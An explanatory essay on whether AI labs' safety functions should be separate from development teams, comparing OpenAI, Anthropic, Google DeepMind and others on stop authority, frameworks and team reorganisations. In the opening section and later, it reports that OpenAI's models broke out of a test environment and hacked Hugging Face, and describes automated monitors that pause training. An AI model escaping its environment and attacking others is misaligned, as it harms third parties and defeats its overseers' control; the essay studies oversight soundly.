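# Separate or merged: safety teams and development teams in AI labs under schedule pressure

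## What does it mean to separate safety from development in an AI lab?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. A lab's development team trains the model, turns it into a product and is responsible for the release date. Its safety function consists of everyone who reduces, measures or rules on the model's risks, whatever team they work on. Labs differ over whether the safety function should report to the executives who build and release models. OpenAI, for example, moved its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

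The choice between separate and merged teams matters most when time is short. Suppose a lab plans to release a model in ten days, and a tester reports that in an automated test the model gave a beginner worryingly good answers about producing a known biological agent. The test only roughly indicates whether the answers would really help anyone. To find out, the lab would need biologists to work with the model for about three weeks, so someone must decide whether to delay the release.

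Schedule pressure means that the deadline leaves less time than the planned work needs, and that whoever causes a delay loses something by it. The losses can be large. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that tighter security for its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had also halted some training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Labs do sometimes wait, then, but OpenAI waited after the damage was done. A lab that holds a release over an ambiguous score accepts the same sort of losses to avoid a harm that might never have happened.

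### Work that improves a model and work that checks it

"Safety" in an AI lab covers four jobs. Alignment researchers look for training methods that make a model behave as its developers intend. Engineers build safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who gets access. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security holes in software. Someone also decides whether the model can be released, based on the test results and the strength of the safeguards.

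Alignment research and safeguards improve the model or the system around it. Testing the model and ruling on whether it is good enough are checks that leave it unchanged, and most of the argument about separation concerns these checks. One person can do several of these jobs, but this can cause problems. For example, the engineer who built a filter is well placed to test it but should not be the one who decides whether it is good enough.

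Testing a model and ruling on the results are also more separate than they look. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes quick evaluations that stand in for real dangers, with scores fixed in advance that signal a possible problem. When a model reaches one of those scores, OpenAI looks at other evidence, including the findings of experts who try to get harmful results out of the model, and then makes what it describes as a "holistic judgment". The ruling therefore depends on opinion as well as measurement, so it matters who makes it.

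OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. A lab that did this in the ten-day case would not need proof from the biologists before acting. It would assume that the model can help a beginner and ask whether the filters are strong enough to prevent that. This is a much better starting point than waiting for proof, but somebody still has to judge the filters within the ten days.

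### What makes a check effective

An effective check finds a problem, reports it and gets it acted on before the harm happens. All three conditions have to hold.

Finding a problem depends on which version of the model the evaluators test and how hard they try to draw out its abilities. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or tools may bring out more. Reporting the problem means getting the result to a person who can decide what to do, without understating how serious it is. A worrying score has not been properly reported if it has become "some open questions on biology" by the third meeting. Acting on the problem need not mean delay, since the lab could strengthen the filter or release the model only to customers it has vetted.

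A safety team's independence does not by itself determine how much harm it prevents. In a hypothetical example, a team that works among the developers finds 90% of dangerous flaws and gets action on 60% of those it finds, preventing 54 harms in a hundred. A more distant team that finds only 60% but gets action on 90% of them also prevents 54. This example optimistically assumes that both teams report everything they find. Anyone arguing for either arrangement has to say whether it improves finding, reporting or action, and how it affects the others.

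Older industries have worked on this problem for longer. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that labs must invent some things, such as alignment techniques and capability tests, but can borrow much of the rest of risk management. He borrows the Three Lines Model.

The model comes from corporate governance and is set out in a position paper by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). People in the first line deliver the product and manage its risks. People in the second line, such as a chief risk officer or a compliance department, give the first line expert help, monitor it and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the company that tests whether the risk controls work and reports to the board on everyone else. These are roles rather than departments, and a company may blend the first two or keep them separate. Even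 when they are separate, second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", because their advice is part of how management decides. Internal auditors are independent because the board hires and fires their head, approves and funds their work plan, and can meet their head without management present.

AI labs fit this scheme awkwardly. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, puts researchers and product developers in the first line, with the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer ultimately responsible for the risks. He leans against assigning the second line to technical safety teams, though they seem natural candidates, and observes that they rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. Medium-sized labs, among which he then counted OpenAI and DeepMind, usually had no internal audit team. Regulators have since moved in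 the same direction as Schuett. According to ASIS International, the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks providers to assign responsibility for risk at five levels, one of them a supervisory board or another independent body.

Schuett looked for good studies of whether the Three Lines Model reduces risk and found none, although most listed companies use it. The model is useful here mainly for its vocabulary, and because it shows that a safety team can be separate from the developers and still be part of management.

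### Five dimensions of independence

A safety team can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. At least five things vary.

Separating safety from development usually refers to the reporting line. The head of a separate safety team does not report to an executive responsible for building or releasing models. An integrated safety team works inside the research or product organisation and reports to its head. A safety chief who reports to the chief executive barely counts as separate, because the chief executive is responsible for the whole business, including releases. The IIA accepts a direct line from a chief risk officer to the board for this kind of reason, and the law in some places requires one at banks.

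Separation also depends on who controls the budget, which in an AI lab means computing power as much as money. Testing a large model takes chips that could otherwise train or run one. If the head of research allocates the chips, they also decide how much testing gets done, even if the organisation chart shows a separate safety team.

Limited access to models and information can lead even a careful team to the wrong answer. Evaluators who receive an early version of the model, or one without the tools that customers will have, can test only that version. Schuett cites an old criticism of the Three Lines Model that applies here: second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

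Stop authority is the right to halt a training run, test or release without the development team's consent. Many safety reviewers lack it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what the group may recommend, from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protection.

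The last dimension is whether the checker's job is protected. People who can lose their job, a promotion or their reputation for reporting problems have a reason to report fewer of them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, the company says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this, saying that they had raised concerns about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control, and that they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. An outsider cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the company employed the researchers, ran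 the investigation and imposed the penalty, and colleagues with concerns of their own will have noticed.

Outside assessors, who examine a lab's models or safety work without being its employees, can be highly independent of the lab on one dimension and heavily dependent on it on another. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI does not employ their staff, so it cannot sack them or pass them over for promotion, but the assessors depend on it almost completely for access. The company promises a good deal of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, selected according to what each evaluation needs.

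*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, describes limits on the access Apollo's assessors have at OpenAI. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, the assessors must bring the company in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what employees tell one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

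Von Arx's objection bears directly on finding problems, because an assessor who reads a document learns what its writer thought worth recording, but may learn something nobody wrote down by talking to an annoyed engineer. Not all of the four are there purely as a check. Goodfire will help debug models during training, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is at least partly improvement work, even though Goodfire is an outsider.

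### The ten days under three arrangements

In a separate arrangement, the evaluators and the people who decide on releases sit outside the development organisation. The tester takes the biology result to the head of safety, who takes it to the chief executive or the board. The safety team isn't responsible for the release date, so it has little reason to soften the news. But to understand the result, the team has to ask the developers whether a late change in training explains the score, and the developers are busy finishing the launch. If the answer comes on day six, four days remain for a study that needs three weeks. The head of safety can then halt the release if the post carries that authority, and otherwise can only argue against it. Separation may also leave the safety team with less expertise. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, two critics of the Three Lines Model, who argued that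 second-line staff often lack the skills to challenge the people they oversee.

An integrated team probably gets further by day two. The tester works alongside the people who trained the model, and one of them may already have traced the answers to a batch of training data and started on a fix. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave a similar reason for the company's reorganisation, saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). But by around day eight, the fix has lowered the score, no biologist has looked at the model, and the executive who must decide whether that is good enough is also responsible for meeting the release date. The release could go ahead without anyone lying, simply because people who want to finish interpret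 an ambiguous score favourably. Arndorfer and Minto similarly argued that second-line staff who work too close to the profit-makers can take on their appetite for risk.

In a mixed arrangement, alignment researchers, safeguard engineers and perhaps some of the evaluators work inside the development organisation, while a separate group repeats the most important tests and decides on the release. In the ten-day case, the developers start on their fix at once. The separate group sees the original result on the same day and says what it would accept, such as a new test of the repaired model and access limited to vetted customers until the biologists have finished. This may be about the best a lab can do in ten days.

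It also takes the most coordination. The developers may assume that the separate group has called the biologists, while the group assumes that the developers have. Schuett lists this mistake among the ways a risk can go unmanaged, and quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Repairing a model also changes it, so the earlier tests may no longer describe it. The separate group then needs time, chips and access to test it again in the last few days before the launch. If the group can only recommend, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, the company's leadership can still release the model on day ten without consulting a biologist.

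## Who can stop a release at the large AI labs?

In the ten-day case, OpenAI's chief executive could release the model against the advice of every safety reviewer in the company, and only the board could reverse the decision. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also make the decision internally, but they divide authority over it differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to relax their requirements if a competitor behaves badly.

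### OpenAI's path from test to release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A tester's worrying score goes into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If the score is below the threshold OpenAI set in advance, SAG may conclude that the model is not High and take no further action. If it is above, SAG can treat the model as High or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study with biologists.

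If SAG treats the model as High, it reads a Safeguards Report, which covers how someone could still cause harm with the model, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. SAG then makes a recommendation, which can include narrower access to the model. It must try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is usually sensible, but on day seven of a ten-day schedule it gives reviewers a reason to hesitate before asking for another three weeks.

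SAG advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. That person can also decide without SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster", so SAG cannot delay a launch by taking its time. The company's leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. A member who held up launches would depend for reappointment on the leaders who had wanted those launches.

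The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board gets "visibility" into the process, and it can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary", which is the only formal power above the chief executive's. But OpenAI does not promise to tell the committee about a disputed release before it happens. The board could still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, but some customers would already have used it.

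Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks specifies who the head of safety reports to. Since July 2026, the safety teams have been integrated under the vice president of research and safety, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) probably relies on them for much of its evidence. Who runs the tests is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

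The second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, exists to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When this framework came out in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers only disasters that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

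Under the legal framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU, also oversees the risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not say whether this board could block a release, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it makes those decisions.

SAG reviews proposed changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, as it does on releases. Material changes to the legal framework go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI has to publish its reasons within 30 days of the update.

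### Stopping work before a release

A model can do damage during training or testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has since published several rules for these pre-release stages.

OpenAI's August 2026 rule on alerts comes closest to real authority to stop work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models as they use tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

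If everyone follows the rule, the work stops within about an hour, and no safety researcher has to win an argument with an executive first. This is a good design for a check under time pressure because uncertainty leads to a pause by default. But it would not help in the ten-day case. The rule covers training and tests in which powerful models use tools, and it depends on the monitors noticing something, so its 30-minute limit would not apply to an ambiguous biology score.

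OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), writing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about how risky something is, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

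OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to each next stage, and the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, which makes SAG's involvement optional. This matters less before an external release, because the Preparedness Framework already sends SAG a report on every covered model. The framework covers fewer systems at the step from research to internal use, so a reviewer under pressure there could clear a model without SAG ever seeing it.

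OpenAI sometimes holds a model back. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate, not to Jain.

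### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic puts a named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of its safety policy. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), staff test a model and report on whether it has reached a dangerous level of capability. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether to go ahead. Read literally, the policy requires both of them to agree to a release. This gives the officer something close to a veto, which no member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has.

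The veto's value depends on who holds it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. In Schuett's scheme, a chief scientific officer belongs to the first line of defense. Someone who does both jobs will understand the evidence and have the standing to stop a launch, but will also be judging work they are partly responsible for.

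Anthropic also has a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to tell both bodies about a decision to proceed, and share the evidence for it, before acting. This was better than OpenAI's arrangement in one respect, because the board heard about the decision while it could still act. But neither body had to approve the decision, and the Trust's main power, choosing directors, is far too slow to use in a ten-day dispute.

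Anthropic rebuilt its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The change that matters most for stopping a model is to Anthropic's pledge to pause training. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that version 2.2 committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models if safeguards fell short, but that its wording on releases was weaker. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

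The argument for this change is that a pause by one careful lab may achieve little if less careful labs carry on and overtake it. But the change weakens the position of anyone inside Anthropic who wants to stop. Under version 2.2, that person could cite missing safeguards and a written promise. Under version 3.0, they also have to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its competitors to pause, and the executives who follow the competition will usually know more about that than the safety staff.

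### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that reaches one of these levels can go on general release only after a governance body inside Google finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version of the framework gave Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body. Outsiders cannot easily tell which body will review a given model, or whether a product executive could overrule its decision. Google DeepMind's framework, OpenAI's frameworks and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy all leave open who the head of safety reports to.

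Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" more than Meta did. Google DeepMind set no criteria for how much risk is acceptable from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and described its capability levels for this risk as "exploratory". A safety team that wanted to stop a release because of this risk would have no agreed threshold to cite.

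The other three labs publish less about who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if Meta cannot reduce the risk. But the threshold is hard to reach because the model has to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta's model would arguably not meet it if another company's model could already do the same.

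xAI sets numerical thresholds for some risks, but describes them as measures that it "may utilize". It also "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide both whether a risk can be justified and whether to act on it. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk for each dangerous capability, and executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release.

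### When a competitor releases first

Suppose that on day eight a rival releases a model that gives the same biological help with weaker filters. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this.

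A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from the rival, holding back a second model prevents little extra harm, and the more careful company loses customers. But the conditions allow a lab to weaken its safeguards a long way. Say OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocks 70%. The clause would let OpenAI lower its own to 75%, which is still more protective than the rival's, provided it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen. A third lab with a similar clause could do the same, and the least careful company would then set the standard for everyone else. Stelling and colleagues raise this worry about all policies that measure risk against competitors.

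Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of OpenAI's conditions, because outsiders can see whether it has happened. OpenAI judges the others itself, at least initially. Rivals' behaviour also affects how SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, because SAG takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose when this changes a decision.

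Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 also made competition a factor in the decision to pause. That decision depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, so even a rival with strong safeguards could be a reason not to pause.

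### How twelve companies' promises scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies using 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each one from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher assessed the governance criteria, another assessed the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

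The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The results for six of the twelve companies follow.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 25% or below |
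| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% or below |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 50% |

The twelve companies scored poorly on independent checks. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft was one of three companies that got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and all twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

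Scores are low partly because the standard comes from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%. Most labs could therefore promise much more about governance by adopting each other's commitments, without waiting for new science.

The scores also involve considerable judgement. xAI's heavily hedged wording on shutting down a system earned the same 50% as Meta's unqualified promise to stop development, while METR did not count xAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall and second on governance. The study discloses this, and its reasoning for every score is public, so readers can check whether G42 was scored generously.

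A larger problem is that a score for a written commitment doesn't show whether the lab keeps it. A lab may ignore excellent published rules, or have strict internal ones that it never publishes. The study cites xAI, which had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them.

The scoring also gives credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. Anthropic's 75% for having a risk officer does not depend on whether the officer also runs research or has ever refused a release. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, which should lead developers to follow their frameworks more closely, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

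Some of these documents have changed since the assessment closed. Anthropic's leading score is for a policy that Version 3 has since replaced, and the earlier policy had a stronger commitment to pause. OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first outlined in it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to finish updating the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, and had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When the rewrite was under way, OpenAI already had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

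## What happened when AI labs merged or dissolved their safety teams?

Since 2024, OpenAI has dissolved three teams that did safety-related work, and in July 2026 it put its remaining safety teams under a research executive. Several people who left the company say that safety suffered. But OpenAI paused training and held back a model in the months after the merger, and nobody outside the company has the data to tell whether they are right.

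### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. The company later stopped looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. Safety Systems worked on releasing advanced models safely, Superalignment looked for ways to align AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness assessed how dangerous OpenAI's models were. Because Superalignment mostly worked on improving alignment while Preparedness mostly checked models, losing Superalignment would weaken the checks on a release much less than losing Preparedness would.

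OpenAI's Superalignment team was the first to be dissolved. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, according to the technology site TNW's article *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The team was never separate in the sense used here, because one of its two leaders from the start was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its researchers into other research groups.

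When Leike resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI has not published how much of the promised 20% the team received. If Leike is right, Superalignment had lost some of its capacity well before OpenAI dissolved it, and an organisation chart would not have shown that loss.

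OpenAI next broke up its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. The team had advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic research moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go.

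Brundage's complaint was milder than Leike's. He had run into problems over what he could publish and wanted more freedom. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His team advised on policy and did not rule on individual models, so its loss would have made little difference to a tester who found a worrying biology score ten days before release.

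OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of "chief futurist". He resigned five months later. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo suspects the same. That description seems too generous to Mission Alignment, a small team with a much vaguer job than Superalignment, which was a technical research team with a claim on a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

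Preparedness outlasted all of these teams but kept changing leaders. In spring 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down and become an intern on an OpenAI team working on healthcare applications. A spokesperson said OpenAI had recently consolidated "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired. This change probably left Preparedness measuring risks more than making decisions about them.

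In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He had run it for about five months when the team became the subject of a public dispute. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. If she was still chairing the Safety Advisory Group, the group lost its chair in the same month that the teams supplying its evidence changed bosses.

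### The July 2026 merger

Maxwell Zeff of Wired first reported the merger on 10 July 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving.

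Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the obscure newsletter aidatumpoint. This is probably right, because Chen announced the change and spoke for OpenAI about it. If so, the people who check OpenAI's models report, two levels up, to the executive who runs the research that produces them.

The new reporting line was in force by 10 July, and may have been some days earlier, since Zeff does not date the memo. But in August Axios, citing Wired, described the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models as still in the middle of a "messy reorganization". July and August therefore probably count as a transition period in any comparison of OpenAI before and after the merger.

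According to Zeff, OpenAI reorganised before Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. OpenAI therefore chose the new structure while it still had a head of safety systems. TNW presented the reorganisation as following Heidecke's exit, which would make it look like a way of filling a gap. Zeff gives no reason for the resignation, so it is a guess, though a plausible one, that Heidecke left because of the merger.

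Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI made the change because it was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". As a result, Chen wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

Before each release, safety staff have to get the right version of the model, learn what changed in training and agree on safeguards with the product team. If releases come twice as often, so does this work. When an evaluator and a researcher have different bosses, a disagreement over whose tests should use the chips first may have to go up two chains of command, while a shared boss can settle it in an afternoon.

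But a shared boss can also settle a dispute in favour of the launch. In the passage Zeff quotes, Chen treats the faster pace as a given that the safety teams must adapt to. OpenAI could have responded to the same problem by hiring more evaluators or releasing less often. Short release cycles make coordination harder, but they also make a reviewer who doesn't share the deadline more useful.

It is unclear how much independence the safety teams lost, because Zeff does not say who Heidecke reported to before the change. According to TNW, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If Heidecke already reported to a research executive, the merger mostly put alignment and the other safety teams under one manager, which would be a much smaller change than moving them out of an independent office.

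### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays that report. According to Adnkronos' Italian account of it, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, existing teams took over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, with no central unit over them. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself.

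An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. OpenAI gave the same statement to a second outlet, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial.

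The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In both, the work continues and a senior specialist is responsible for each kind of risk. They differ over whether these specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement does not mention a head of Preparedness, although Engadget noted in July that the company still employed one. The statement calls Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

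Whether the specialists work as a team could affect which dangers they notice. A model might be fairly good at both biology and hacking, but below the danger threshold for each. Someone might use it to break into a laboratory and then to understand the files they stole. A biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist who work apart could each clear this model, because each sees only half of the danger. A central team has a better chance of noticing the combination. According to OpenAI, Jain is in a position to notice it, but she also runs the rest of the safety organisation.

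The evidence doesn't fully support TNW's stronger claim that senior people inside the teams that ship the product now make the decisions about critical risks. OpenAI says that the specialists report to the head of safety, and the "existing teams" mentioned by the Financial Times could well be safety teams. TNW also gave the case for splitting up the work, that a central unit may file warnings without acting on them, while specialists close to the engineers can get something done about them.

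The dispute over the name distracts from the reporting line, which neither side contests. The specialists who measure catastrophic risk report to Jain, who reports to Glaese. If the biology specialist wanted to delay a launch in the ten-day case, the objection would go up through the research organisation. The findings should also reach the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

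Other companies had broken up similar teams before OpenAI did. Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team to other parts of the company in autumn 2022 and laid off the remaining members in March 2023. The team had helped product designers apply Microsoft's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff into the group building its generative AI products.

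Microsoft and Meta kept different parts of their AI ethics work, though news coverage treated both reorganizations as cuts. Microsoft kept a central office but lost specialists who had worked with its designers, so its rules may have had less effect on products. Meta kept most of its specialists and moved them closer to the products, but lost the team that could have reviewed those products from outside the product groups. Microsoft's case also shows that further changes can follow a merger. People who move into product teams have new managers and deadlines, and those who stay behind form a smaller team that is easier to cut.

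Much less is publicly known about how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have reorganized their safety staff since 2025. OpenAI's history may look unusually turbulent partly because so many of its former employees talk to reporters.

### Do these changes mean weaker safety?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout.

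Losing nearly half of a group in a few months hurts its work, whatever the reason. The people who leave know which tests gave misleading results and which engineer to ask about them, and their replacements need months to learn this. But Kokotajlo had already left when he gave the figure, so he must have relied partly on what others told him. The count also depends on who qualifies as an AGI safety researcher. It might have excluded someone who moved from Superalignment to a product team and continued similar work.

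Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in 2026 after less than a year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, so her departure would leave nobody there working on ethics full-time unless OpenAI replaces her.

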